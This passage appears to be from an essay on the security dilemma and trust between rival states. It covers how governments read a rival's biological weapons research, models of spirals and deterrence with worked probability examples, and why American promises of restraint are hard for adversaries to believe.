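# Trust between rival states and the reading of weapons research as a threat

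## Restraint, trust and weapons research: the basic ideas

Governments study dangerous weapons to build them and to protect their own people against them. From outside, the two kinds of research can look much the same. When a government says its research is purely defensive, its rivals must decide whether to believe it, usually with little evidence and a lot to lose if they are wrong. Scholars of international politics have studied versions of this problem since the early Cold War, mostly for nuclear weapons. The problem is harder with biological weapons, because the research fits into a few ordinary-looking buildings and overlaps with medicine.

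A standard example is the United States' announcement on 25 November 1969 that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme, a step that Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, calls highly unusual and unanticipated. The Americans destroyed their stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities, but kept researching vaccines and other protection. A rival's leaders could take all this at face value, or they could conclude that the weapons work was continuing in secret, with the defensive laboratories as its cover. Soviet leaders did conclude something like that, and according to the history of the Soviet programme described in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they appear to have raised production of an anthrax weapon because of it. They were wrong, but it is less clear what evidence at the time could have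 shown them that.

Habitually taking rivals at their word would have worked no better. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how Moscow decided to set up a large new biological weapons programme in secret at about the time Washington was shutting its own down.

### Why research is harder to judge than weapons

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a founding paper on mistrust between states, points out that a state must develop and deploy offensive weapons before it can attack, which nearly always takes long enough for others to notice. A peaceful neighbour can therefore keep modest forces and wait for the warning. Weapons research is easier to hide than an armoured division and gives much less warning.

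Weapons research can start small. The Soviet biological weapons programme grew out of a single laboratory that the army set up in Moscow in the 1920s under the name Scientific Research Institute of Health. Secrecy hides the purpose of the work even more thoroughly than its location. Zilinskas reports that Russia still keeps the Soviet documents on the offensive programme classified, and that most of what outsiders know comes from people who worked in its civilian branch. Even the managers among them lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions. A foreign intelligence officer who recruited one of those managers would have got a fair account of the experiments but a poor one of why the Politburo wanted them.

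The same experiment can also serve several purposes. In 1937 Abram Berlin, deputy director of a Soviet army institute that belonged to the weapons programme, caught plague while working on a new vaccine. He travelled to Moscow to report on his progress before he showed symptoms, infected two people there, and all three died. The vaccine could have protected civilians in an epidemic, and also Soviet troops in a war in which their own side was spreading plague. A visitor might have watched the whole experiment without learning which of these uses the army had in mind.

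The main difficulty is that research shows what a state could do later much better than it shows what the state intends. Once a team has learned to grow and test a dangerous microbe, its government has the option to use it, whether or not anyone plans to. Quite possibly nobody has decided whether to use it, so a rival's question about what the programme is for may not have an answer yet.

### Threats, promises and information

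Most of the vocabulary for these problems comes from deterrence theory. Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harmful consequences for it. For example, the United States and South Korea keep forces ready to strike back if North Korea invades the South, so that North Korea's leaders expect an invasion to do them more harm than good.

Every deterrent threat carries an assurance, a promise that the punishment will not follow if the other side holds back. Knopf (2010), in *Security Assurances*, quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked out much of the theory: "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also hears "And if you stop I won't." Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop, so deterrence can fail even when the threat is believable. Knopf bases this point on logic, and in 2010 he knew of no study that had tried to count how many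 deterrence failures came from assurances that the other side did not believe. Pauly (2025), in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, argues that when Washington and Seoul threaten to punish North Korea unless it gives up its nuclear weapons, they weaken the promise that it will be safe as long as it does not use them. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) stresses that any attempt to coerce a state also depends on a believable promise, because the target must expect to be punished if it refuses and spared if it complies.

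Under mutual assurance, each side believes that the other will hold back if it holds back itself. The 1922 Washington naval bargain between the United States and Japan came close to this. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's fleet was then too small to beat the American fleet except near Japan, while an American fleet crossing the ocean would have had no protected bases. Jervis quotes a Japanese diplomat who described the aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense." The arrangement had a weakness, since Japan could still have taken the Philippines.

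Reassurance covers the steps a state takes to convince a rival that it does not intend to attack. Assurance is conditional and travels with a threat, whereas reassurance amounts to "I mean you no harm", in Pauly's gloss, and can take the place of a threat altogether. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba in 1962, he also told President Kennedy that Soviet leaders understood perfectly well that they could not successfully attack the United States. He wanted Kennedy to see that there was nothing to pre-empt. (Diplomats also speak of assuring or reassuring allies, by which they mean a promise to come to an ally's defence. That is a separate subject.)

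Reassurance is worth attempting because of the security dilemma, in which measures a state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and prompt them to respond. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do that could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. Germany built its own fleet, which Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, thought could only be meant for attack. Jervis calls the British view half correct. The German fleet was an anti-British instrument, but British officials often overlooked how their own ships looked from Berlin. The dilemma can trap two security-seeking states, which prefer mutual restraint to gaining at each other's expense, even if both are honest about their aims. An expansionist state poses a different problem because it would exploit a rival's restraint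 if it could, and much of the difficulty lies in telling which kind of state one is facing.

Verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or surveillance, whether a state keeps an agreement. Under New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, each country's inspectors could visit the other's missile bases and count warheads. Transparency is information that a state gives about its own activities, whether or not anyone can check it. Pauly suggests, as an early step with North Korea, that governments announce missile tests before the launch. Neighbours would then know that a launch was coming, which is useful when tensions are high, but they would have to trust the stated purpose of the test, which could be a lie.

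### Promises that nobody can enforce

A company that breaks a contract can end up in court, but no court or police force has similar authority over states. Jervis bases his whole argument on this absence and illustrates it with a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag and eat well if all of them keep their posts. If one man leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each will still chase a rabbit if he doubts the others, and he may doubt them merely because he suspects that they doubt him.

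States face a worse problem than the hunters do, because their dealings with each other have no end. A government that is content today may not be content in ten years, and Jervis writes that leaders "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path." Scholars call this the commitment problem, the difficulty of believing a promise that its maker will be free to break later. It would remain even if leaders could read each other's minds, because someone else may be in office when the promise has to be kept.

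Jervis quotes an example of such reasoning from a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways in Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The writer reckoned that Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it alone built a line, and that Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage if it alone did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would only have spent the money. The writer concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the case in which neither country did, and assumed that a British railway was defensive and a Russian one offensive.

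How far a government can trust a rival depends on how much harm it would suffer if that trust were mistaken. American officials who opposed a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while the programme's supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. According to Jervis, the two sides disagreed mainly about how much harm a late start would do, and for the supporters even a small chance of a secret Soviet programme was reason enough to go ahead. A state that fears ruin from a single surprise will act on weaker evidence than one that can absorb some cheating.

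Agreements ease these problems but do not remove them. The declaration that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen in November 2026 is a fairly clear example of an unenforceable promise. The three leaders said that nuclear war must never be fought and pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

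Formal treaties go further, and they supply most of the evidence on whether openness reduces mistrust. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans the development, production, acquisition, transfer and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectorate. It also has no way to verify that its members comply, as the UN Secretary-General complained in remarks reported in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

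The nuclear record is different, because from 1972 onwards Washington and Moscow signed a series of treaties limiting their nuclear forces, and several of the later ones let each side inspect the other. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) observed in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that this left the two countries with no shared limit on their long-range nuclear arms for the first time in decades.

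Jervis thinks inspection is often enough to make cooperation possible between states that are each willing to cooperate if the other does, because it calms present worries and gives warning of trouble. He notes, however, that even a perfect inspection system could not guarantee that the other side will stay peaceful.

### What a rival can do, what it intends, and what it gains by accusing

Arguments about a foreign laboratory tend to treat three separate questions as one. Each needs a different kind of evidence, and a confident answer to one does little to answer the others.

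A rival's capability depends on its buildings, stocks, equipment and trained people. This is the easiest aspect of a rival to assess, and inspectors can often make real progress on it. In research, a rival can usually do more than it is doing now, as can every country with a decent pharmaceutical industry.

A rival's intentions are harder to judge, because a state with bad intentions has every reason to appear to have good ones. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that governments find it systematically harder to show a rival that their goals are compatible than to show that they will fight over a disputed asset. A weak but rising state may behave well only because it has to, so its conduct now is a poor guide to its conduct once it is strong. The gestures that would convince a rival also often leave an honest state vulnerable, so honest states hesitate to make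 them and become difficult to tell from dishonest ones. Defensive research fits this pattern. A government could go a long way towards proving that its biological laboratories hide no weapons work by closing them, but it would then have no vaccines if someone attacked. Yoder concludes that the obstacles to reassurance are larger than earlier theorists had allowed, though not that reassurance is impossible.

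A government can also gain from accusing others, whether or not it believes the accusation. An accusation can excuse the accuser's own programme, drive away a rival's friends or change the subject. The Soviet Union cultivated the image that only ruthless capitalist states had biological and chemical weapons, while it merely sought to defend against them. In February 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov undercut this image by declaring in public that the country was "fully prepared" to use such weapons on an aggressor's soil if an enemy used them first. Zilinskas writes that the civilian leaders in the Kremlin considered this a gross indiscretion.

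Denials are just as easy to make. In 1992 a directorate of the Russian Defence Ministry dismissed American suspicions as "absolute lies" and said that all work on biological weapons had stopped in 1975, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Russia Rejects Germ Charges*. The same year President Boris Yeltsin said publicly that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the BWC. The convention only came into force in 1975, so the two statements can hardly both be true. Under Vladimir Putin, senior officials went back to saying that the programme had been strictly defensive.

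An official may believe an accusation and also benefit from it, and a cynical accusation may turn out to be correct, so an accuser's motive cannot settle whether the accusation is true. The best evidence of what a government believes is probably what it does where no foreign audience can see. By that test, the extra anthrax production is better evidence of Soviet beliefs than any number of speeches, because the Soviet Union kept it secret and could win no propaganda victory with it. Even this evidence needs care, because a ministry that reports a hidden programme abroad can ask for money to match it, and the people who write such reports know that.

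## How defensive preparations come to look like plans for attack

The German scholar John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950, and at about the same time the English historian Herbert Butterfield described the same problem under another name. Herz attributed it to the lack of any authority above states, while Butterfield attributed it to fear and the human capacity for evil, and thought it lay behind every war. Neither paid much attention to the material conditions that make it milder or worse.

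In 1978 Jervis asked, on such a gloomy account, "why are we not all dead?" His answer depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether an observer can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other.

### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis says attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy a rival's army and take its land than to defend one's own. As a rough test, he suggests asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. If it can spend less, arms races tend to die down because each reply can be smaller than the move that provoked it. If it must spend more, the state cannot safely wait for clear evidence of a threat, and its leaders become quick to read ambiguous evidence as hostile.

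Leaders act on their beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage, and they can be badly wrong. Bismarck's quick, easy victories convinced European governments that the next war would also favour whoever attacked first, so they armed heavily and raced to mobilise in 1914. In the war that followed, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage.

Telling offensive from defensive preparations is often harder still. At a disarmament conference between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga remarked that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at." Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that some things fall clearly on one side of a line even when the line is blurred, and most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. But even a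 fort can help an aggressor. Churchill reported that in 1936 the German foreign minister expected the countries of central Europe to rethink their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border, because they would see that France could not enter Germany to help them.

Jervis combines the two variables into four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
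|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm just as aggressors do, and everyone has a reason to strike first. | A security dilemma exists, but peaceful states can often find policies that leave each other safe. |
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get warning of an attack. | Doubly stable. |

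He places Europe before 1914 near the top left and most of history at the top right. He thinks the bottom right would also have described the first decade of the twentieth century if the leaders of the time had understood their weapons.

Much research on dangerous microbes serves both attack and defence, so it belongs with the cases in which Jervis says the two are hard to tell apart. He discusses a very similar problem with nuclear weapons. Submarine-launched missiles are good for retaliation but poor at destroying other submarines, so a state that wanted only to deter could reassure its rival by giving up research into hunting submarines. But it needs that research to learn what the rival might do to its own fleet and to be confident that the fleet is safe. A rival watching the research would see a state learning to destroy its deterrent. Jervis thought the United States might still gain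 by giving up some ability to protect its shipping in a long war in Europe, a threat he considered unlikely, if this calmed Soviet fears for their missile submarines.

When observers cannot infer a state's intentions from the kind of weapons it builds, they look at how many it builds. In January 1939 Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain answered that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. He was right to be suspicious, but Jervis warns that this reasoning is often wrong, because states underestimate how threatening they look and therefore how much defence a rival will think it needs.

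### Two theories of the same quarrel

Two officials can agree on all the facts about a rival's weapons and still recommend opposite policies because they hold different theories of why rivals fight. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for hostility and responds in ways that confirm the other's fears. Firmness makes this worse, while a well-judged concession can ease the tension. In the deterrence model, only the prospect of punishment keeps one side from attacking, and concessions lead that side to think punishment is unlikely.

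*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) presents the spiral and deterrence models as games. In the spiral game, each peaceful player prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome. In the deterrence game, the potential attacker does best by attacking an opponent who does not respond. Adding false alarms to the deterrence game increases both attacks and retaliation. A defender who often mistakes innocent behaviour for an attack becomes reluctant to retaliate, so the attacker attacks more often until the defender finds the alarms believable again.

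Leaders can go wrong by applying either model to the wrong rival. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally compared the new NATO treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, agreed and quoted the Bible: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Jervis uses the exchange to show how a government convinced that its peaceful aims are obvious can treat any objection as evidence of guilt. By this reasoning, the Soviet Union knew that the alliance was defensive, so it would object only if it was planning aggression. Neither man considered that the Soviet Union might have peaceful aims and still fear the alliance.

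British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite mistake. Partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War, they tended to think Hitler wanted only to correct limited and legitimate grievances. Conciliation might have worked well with a nervous but satisfied Germany, but with Hitler it helped lead to a war that devastated Europe. Leaders who are alert to the security dilemma can therefore still misjudge a rival, because that alertness makes a real aggressor easier to excuse.

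### How much trust restraint requires

The spiral model is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a security-seeking state must choose between restraint and arming before it knows what its rival will choose. It values the four possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | −2 |
| **State arms** | 2 | 1 |

The state does best under mutual restraint and worst if it holds back while the rival arms. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 3p − 2(1 − p) on average and arming is worth 2p + (1 − p). Arming is worth more when p is below 0.75, so the state will arm even against a rival that it considers 70 per cent likely to hold back. If the worst outcome is worth −8 instead of −2, the threshold rises to 0.9.

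In general, write R for the value of mutual restraint, A for arming alone, M for mutual arming and E for restraint that the rival exploits. A security-seeking state holds back only if p is at least

(M − E) / [(R − A) + (M − E)].

M − E is the state's loss from misplaced trust, when it holds back and the rival arms. R − A is its loss from misplaced suspicion, when it arms and the rival would have held back. The threshold depends only on the ratio of these losses. If the loss from misplaced trust is three times as large, the state needs odds of three to one that the rival will hold back, which is the probability of 0.75 above.

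Acemoglu and Wolitzky derive the same condition, expressed as the highest level of mistrust at which peace is possible, here 0.25 or 0.1. They add that mutual arming is the only stable outcome above this limit. Below it, restraint is possible but, as with Rousseau's hunters, not guaranteed.

Now suppose the state learns something about its rival. Assume that a security-seeking rival would hold back and an expansionist one would arm, so that p is also the probability that the rival is security-seeking. The state starts at 0.8, above the 0.75 threshold, and holds back. Then its spies discover that the rival has been doing secret weapons research. The state believes that half of security-seeking rivals would do such research, for protection, and that nine in ten expansionist ones would. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, its trust becomes

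(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.40 / 0.58 ≈ 0.69.

The state puts the probability that its rival is peaceful below 0.75, so it arms, even though it still thinks the rival is more than twice as likely to be peaceful as not. This reasoning is neither paranoid nor careless. The rival may really have been peaceful, and may now discover the state's new weapons and make the same calculation about the state.

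The result depends on the state's estimate that half of security-seeking rivals would do secret defensive research. If it put the share at seven in ten, its trust would fall only to about 0.76 and it would continue to hold back. A government that runs such research knows its own reasons for secrecy and probably finds them ordinary. A foreign service that does not know those reasons may put the share much lower, and the two governments will then disagree about what the same laboratory proves.

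Suppose the rival responds to the discovery by declaring that its research is purely defensive. A security-seeking state and an expansionist one would both say this, and could do so equally easily, so by Bayes' rule trust stays at 0.69. To raise it, the rival would have to do something that an expansionist state would be less willing to do than a security-seeking one.

A state that feared the loss of 8 would have armed before any discovery, because its starting trust of 0.8 was too low. Governments in that position may later cite a rival's secret laboratory as their reason for arming, even though it was not the cause.

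### Misread actions and beliefs about beliefs

In the example so far, the state discovers real research, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider cases where a state sees something that is not there. They distinguish three kinds of ignorance. Mistrust is doubt about a rival's aims or abilities. Misperception is misreading what the rival did. Misunderstanding is a state's ignorance of how the rival has read its actions or how much the rival now trusts it.

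Taiwan illustrates how rival states can misunderstand each other. At a security conference in 2022, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said that American policy on the island had not changed but China's had. His Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, said that Taiwanese independence forces and outsiders were changing the status quo. Most Americans saw the visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, as consistent with the existing arrangement, while China saw it as a major escalation. Each side considered its own conduct normal.

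In a version of the model that includes misperception, one state moves first and the other responds to what it sees. A restrained move sometimes looks hostile, but a hostile move never looks restrained. With the payoffs of the worked example and no misreading, the first state needs a trust of only 0.6 instead of 0.75, because a peaceful rival will see its restraint and return it. A one in ten chance of misreading raises the requirement to about 0.67, and a one in five chance raises it to 0.75. Letting a rival see one's restraint before it chooses therefore makes peace easier, as long as the rival sees fairly clearly.

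Better intelligence makes false alarms rarer but also more convincing, so a single misreading can do surprising damage to a state's trust in its rival when the state is confident in what it sees. Suppose a state puts its trust at 0.8 and knows that one restrained move in ten looks hostile. When it sees an apparently hostile move, its trust falls to 0.29. If it thinks only one restrained move in a hundred looks hostile, its trust falls to 0.04, because it sees almost no innocent explanation.

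Suppose state A holds back and state B mistakes this for a hostile act. B moves first in the next round, and it arms. What happens next depends on whether A knows about B's mistake. If A knows, it can explain B's arming without assuming bad intentions, and it keeps showing restraint until B sees that restraint correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two peaceful states in this position always end up at peace.

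If A does not know whether B misread the earlier move, it must treat B's arming as evidence about B's intentions. Even allowing for a misreading, A's trust falls from 0.8 to about 0.43 with the numbers above, which is too low for restraint. A therefore arms, which confirms B's suspicion. Both peaceful states now behave exactly as expansionist states would, so neither discovers its mistake, and a single misreading in the first round leaves them permanently hostile.

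The proof assumes that the players care only about the current round. Real governments look further ahead and might risk an overture for future peace, which should make permanent traps rarer than in the model. But the model's central assumption, that a state cannot see its rival's misreadings, fits weapons research well. A government seldom learns what a foreign intelligence service has concluded about its laboratories. It has little chance to correct a mistake if the rival responds in secret, as the Soviet Union apparently did when it raised anthrax production.

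Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider rivals with short memories, who know how the other side behaved last time but not how the quarrel began. After fighting for a while, these rivals reason that the hostility proves little because there have been so many chances for an accident to cause it, and they try peace again until the cycle repeats. With the example's numbers, they would try peace every seventh round if one action in ten were misread, but would wait forty-nine rounds if it were one in a hundred, because an accident that rare looks so much like real malice. The model simplifies history a good deal, but the economists see a similar pattern in Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought repeated civil wars from 1851 onwards and hardliners eventually negotiated the power-sharing agreement of 1957.

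### Whether states should assume the worst

Some theorists think such calculations are irrelevant because no state can safely trust a rival at all. John Mearsheimer, the leading offensive realist, assumes that great powers want above all to survive and can never be certain of one another's intentions. He concludes that they must fear each other and gather as much power as they can. One could read this argument using the threshold formula. The threshold approaches 1 as the outcome of misplaced trust gets worse, so if that outcome could be national extinction, no realistic amount of trust is enough.

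Defensive realists accept that states have no protector but deny that this always makes them rivals for power. Kenneth Waltz, whom Acemoglu and Wolitzky place in this camp, wrote that a state of war can exist even if all states seek only their own safety. Mearsheimer agrees, but he and Waltz differ over how often safety requires taking something from others. Jervis provides much of the defensive realist reply, since his four situations imply that the harm from misplaced trust varies with weapons and geography. Where that harm is small, a state can wait for better evidence and avoid needless arms races. Offensive realists answer that leaders rarely agree on whether attack or defence has the advantage and that most weapons serve both purposes. This objection has some force for tanks but is much stronger for laboratories.

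Andrew Kydd, who turned the spiral model into a formal theory, argued in a 2005 book that two states that want only security will usually learn the truth about each other, because evidence supports true beliefs more often than false ones. Tragic spirals between two such states should therefore make up only a small proportion of conflicts, especially as information improves, and most spirals should involve at least one state with hostile aims. If Kydd is right, a government in a bitter arms race should suspect that its rival, or perhaps the government itself, wants more than security.

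The worked example suggests how much this depends on the quality of the evidence. Suppose that 80 per cent of rivals are security-seeking, as the state believes, and that the state arms against any rival it finds doing secret research. If it finds such research in half of the security-seeking rivals and nine-tenths of the expansionists, 69 per cent of the rivals it arms against are security-seeking. If only one in ten security-seeking rivals did secret research, the figure would fall to 31 per cent. Kydd's claim needs evidence that separates the two kinds of state sharply, as in the second case.

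Acemoglu and Wolitzky also object that, in their model with short memories, better information makes accidental conflicts less frequent but longer. The time that peaceful states spend in conflict does not fall to zero even when misreadings become extremely rare. They conclude that Waltz and Mearsheimer are closer to being right on this point than Kydd. These arguments remain theoretical. Nobody has a reliable count of how many historical spirals involved two peaceful states, and a historian making one would have to determine intentions that the rivals themselves failed to determine.

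### How leaders and intelligence services read a rival

Yarhi-Milo's 2013 article *In the Eye of the Beholder* draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine whether governments assume the worst about a rival's intentions, and what evidence they use. It covers British views of Nazi Germany, and views of the Soviet Union in the Carter administration and in Reagan's second term. She found that political leaders did not automatically infer bad intentions from growing armaments, as offensive realists say they should. They tried to work out what the other side wanted, and gave great weight to vivid experiences such as face-to-face meetings, including private assurances that required no sacrifice from the speaker.

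The Carter administration provides the clearest example. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, arrived with a darker view of the Soviet Union than the president or Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state. When Soviet and Cuban forces intervened in Ethiopia in 1978, Brzezinski thought they were following a larger plan, while Vance thought they were being opportunistic. Carter grew more distrustful but did not accept Brzezinski's conclusion until the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Carter had met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in Vienna six months earlier and felt they had reached an understanding. He took Brezhnev's excuse for the invasion as an insult to his intelligence. Vance thought the invasion was an aberration with a mainly defensive motive. None of the three men cited the Soviet military build-up to explain his view of Soviet intentions, although it was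 large and would have helped Brzezinski's case.

American intelligence agencies, by contrast, based their national estimates of Soviet intentions in this period mostly on Soviet military strength, and the agencies that rated Soviet forces highest also expected the most aggressive conduct. Yarhi-Milo attributes this to habit and expertise, since intelligence services know how to count missiles but have no comparable method for judging intentions. She also found the reasoning circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet capabilities and then inferred intentions from those estimates. Much the same could happen with research. An analyst who assumes that a laboratory serves a weapons programme will estimate a larger output from it, and that estimate will then look like proof of the programme.

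In the 1930s the British chiefs of staff repeatedly judged the danger of war by the pace of German rearmament. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939.

Prior belief shaped how leaders read even dramatic evidence. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, never changed his mind about Soviet expansionism, despite a series of major concessions by Mikhail Gorbachev. The political scientist Ole Holsti had described this pattern in a 1962 study of John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, who attributed hostile Soviet behaviour to Soviet character and friendly behaviour to weakness or necessity. Scholars call this the "inherent bad faith" model of a rival. In terms of the worked example, Dulles assumed that an expansionist state was as likely as a peaceful one to make a friendly gesture, so no gesture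 could raise his trust. He might have been right about any particular gesture, but someone who reasons this way cannot find out that he is wrong.

Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish whose reading was correct. All her cases concern democracies judging dictatorships, because the archives of non-democratic governments are too thin to study in the same way. There is therefore much less documentation of how officials in Moscow, Beijing or Tehran have read American intentions than of how American officials have read theirs.

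### Whether seeing the rival's side helps

If misjudged fear drives spirals, the remedy is for each side to see things as the other does. Duck of Minerva's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington* recommends that American officials do something similar by asking how each American step feeds China's distorted view of American aims, and whether a Chinese move they dislike is a response to something the United States did first.

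*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, a 2024 paper by Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek, reports paired survey experiments that compared how the Chinese and American publics reacted to each other. Respondents in both countries reasoned in ways that fit the security dilemma, the Chinese more strongly than the Americans. Prompting people to take the rival's perspective changed which policies they preferred, but often pushed them towards escalation instead of cooperation. This is probably because people who already think a rival is hostile will imagine it having hostile thoughts.

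Abbe (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a monograph for American defence officials. She regards taking the other side's perspective as necessary in competition with China but warns that it can amplify conflict. American observers tend towards egocentric bias, a relative of mirror-imaging, in which people assume that a rival thinks as they do, while Chinese observers tend towards lopsided, adversarial perceptions. An American who mirror-images might expect China to see an American laboratory as the ordinary precaution Americans take it to be, and then take Chinese objections for propaganda.

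Ministers and generals probably respond more like the ordinary people in these experiments than critics of such work assume, though the results might still not apply to them. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the general public and found that political scientists had overstated how differently elites and the public make decisions. Working in groups does not seem to solve the problem either. In a large experiment that Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues published in 2025, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised it less after receiving new information. A cabinet committee that forms a bad first impression of a foreign weapons programme may be harder to persuade than any one of its members.

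Time to think may help more. Across four studies, including an experiment under time pressure and an analysis of Cold War American officials' language, Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer found that people thinking quickly favoured retaliation and the deterrence model, while those thinking carefully tended towards diplomacy. This conflicts with the popular image of deterrence as calculated and reassurance as a soft-hearted impulse, though it does not show that the quick answer is wrong about any given rival.

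Power may also distort judgement. *The Damocles Delusion* reports evidence that a sense of power makes people see more threat, whereas Jervis expected states with a wide margin of safety to take a relaxed view of threats, a description that should fit the United States better than almost any of its rivals. Russian elites' sense of their country's power predicted how threatened they felt more consistently than competing explanations did, and in an experiment Americans perceived more threat when power was rising than when it was falling. American diplomatic documents from the Cold War show the same association in private deliberations about the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. If the effect is general, gaining power would not necessarily make the United States calmer about Russian or Chinese weapons research, or make Russia or China calmer about American research.

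## Why American promises of restraint are hard for adversaries to believe

American power also affects how other governments interpret American promises. Schelling thought a threat could work only if the target expected to be spared for complying. That promise is easier to believe when the threat is meant to deter, because the threatening state shows its restraint every day by doing nothing. When a state instead demands a change of policy, which Schelling called compellence, it has no such daily evidence to offer. A government that retreats one mile on request cannot know whether a demand for a second mile will follow, and Schelling thought that little except a long record of kept promises could persuade it that none would.

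Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that the Cold War hid this difficulty because Washington and Moscow could destroy each other, which gave each good reason to believe that the other would match its restraint. After the Soviet collapse the United States had no military equal, and it increasingly used threats to make weaker states change course. The results have been poor. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Reid Pauly's 2025 book *The Art of Coercion*, puts the success rate of American threats at 18, 29 or 31 per cent, depending on how they are counted. These figures probably understate the effect of American pressure, because a government that expects to lose a confrontation often gives way before the United States formally threatens it.

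### How strength weakens a promise

A government facing a threat has to estimate two probabilities: the chance t that it will be punished if it defies the demand, and the chance a that it will be punished even if it complies. Write H for the harm of the punishment and C for the cost of the concession. Defiance then costs tH on average and compliance costs C + aH, so the government should comply only if

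(t − a)H > C.

A believable threat makes t large, but that achieves little if a is also large. Suppose H is 10, C is 4, and three states of different strength make the same demand.

| Threatening state | Chance of punishment after defiance | Chance of punishment after compliance | Average cost of defying | Average cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Strong | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 | 5 |
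| Overwhelmingly strong | 0.95 | 0.60 | 9.5 | 10 |

The target does best to defy the weak state, give way to the strong one and defy the overwhelmingly strong one. The last column rises because a stronger state is more likely to win a war and can more easily come back with another demand, so the target suspects that more demands will follow. The table shows one way the loss of trust could outweigh the gain in fear, though Cebul and colleagues do not claim that it always does.

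Harsher punishment can make up for a weak promise. If H were 20 instead of 10, the target would lose 19 by defying the overwhelmingly strong state and 16 by complying. But no threat is severe enough to make the target comply if it expects the same treatment whatever it does.

Giving way is harder to justify when the concession is disarmament, because the target loses part of its protection. Suppose that a state that has surrendered its weapons would lose 40 from an attack instead of 10. Giving way to the merely strong state would then bring an expected loss of 4 + 0.1 × 40 = 8, against 7 for defiance, even though the chance of betrayal is still only one in ten. Theorists of war often reserve the term "commitment problem" for bargains of this kind, which shift the balance of power so far that the winner no longer has a reason to honour them.

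Some scholars doubt that promises matter this much. A government that has already got what it wanted should normally stop, because punishing a state takes money and lives. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, a formal model by Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus, implies that threats are widely useful but assurances are necessary only when war would break out without them. Others offer different explanations for why American threats have failed. Dianne Chamberlain argues that these threats require so little sacrifice to carry out that they reveal little resolve, and Todd Sechser argues that weak states resist strong ones to earn a reputation for toughness. Sechser's explanation still depends on distrust, since a state has no use for such a reputation unless it expects more demands.

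### An experiment with China as the stronger power

In March 2018 Cebul and colleagues gave a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans a scenario set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and said it looked forward to peaceful relations. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had the stronger forces in the region, and whether China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over the Paracel Islands or pressed Vietnam for further concessions.

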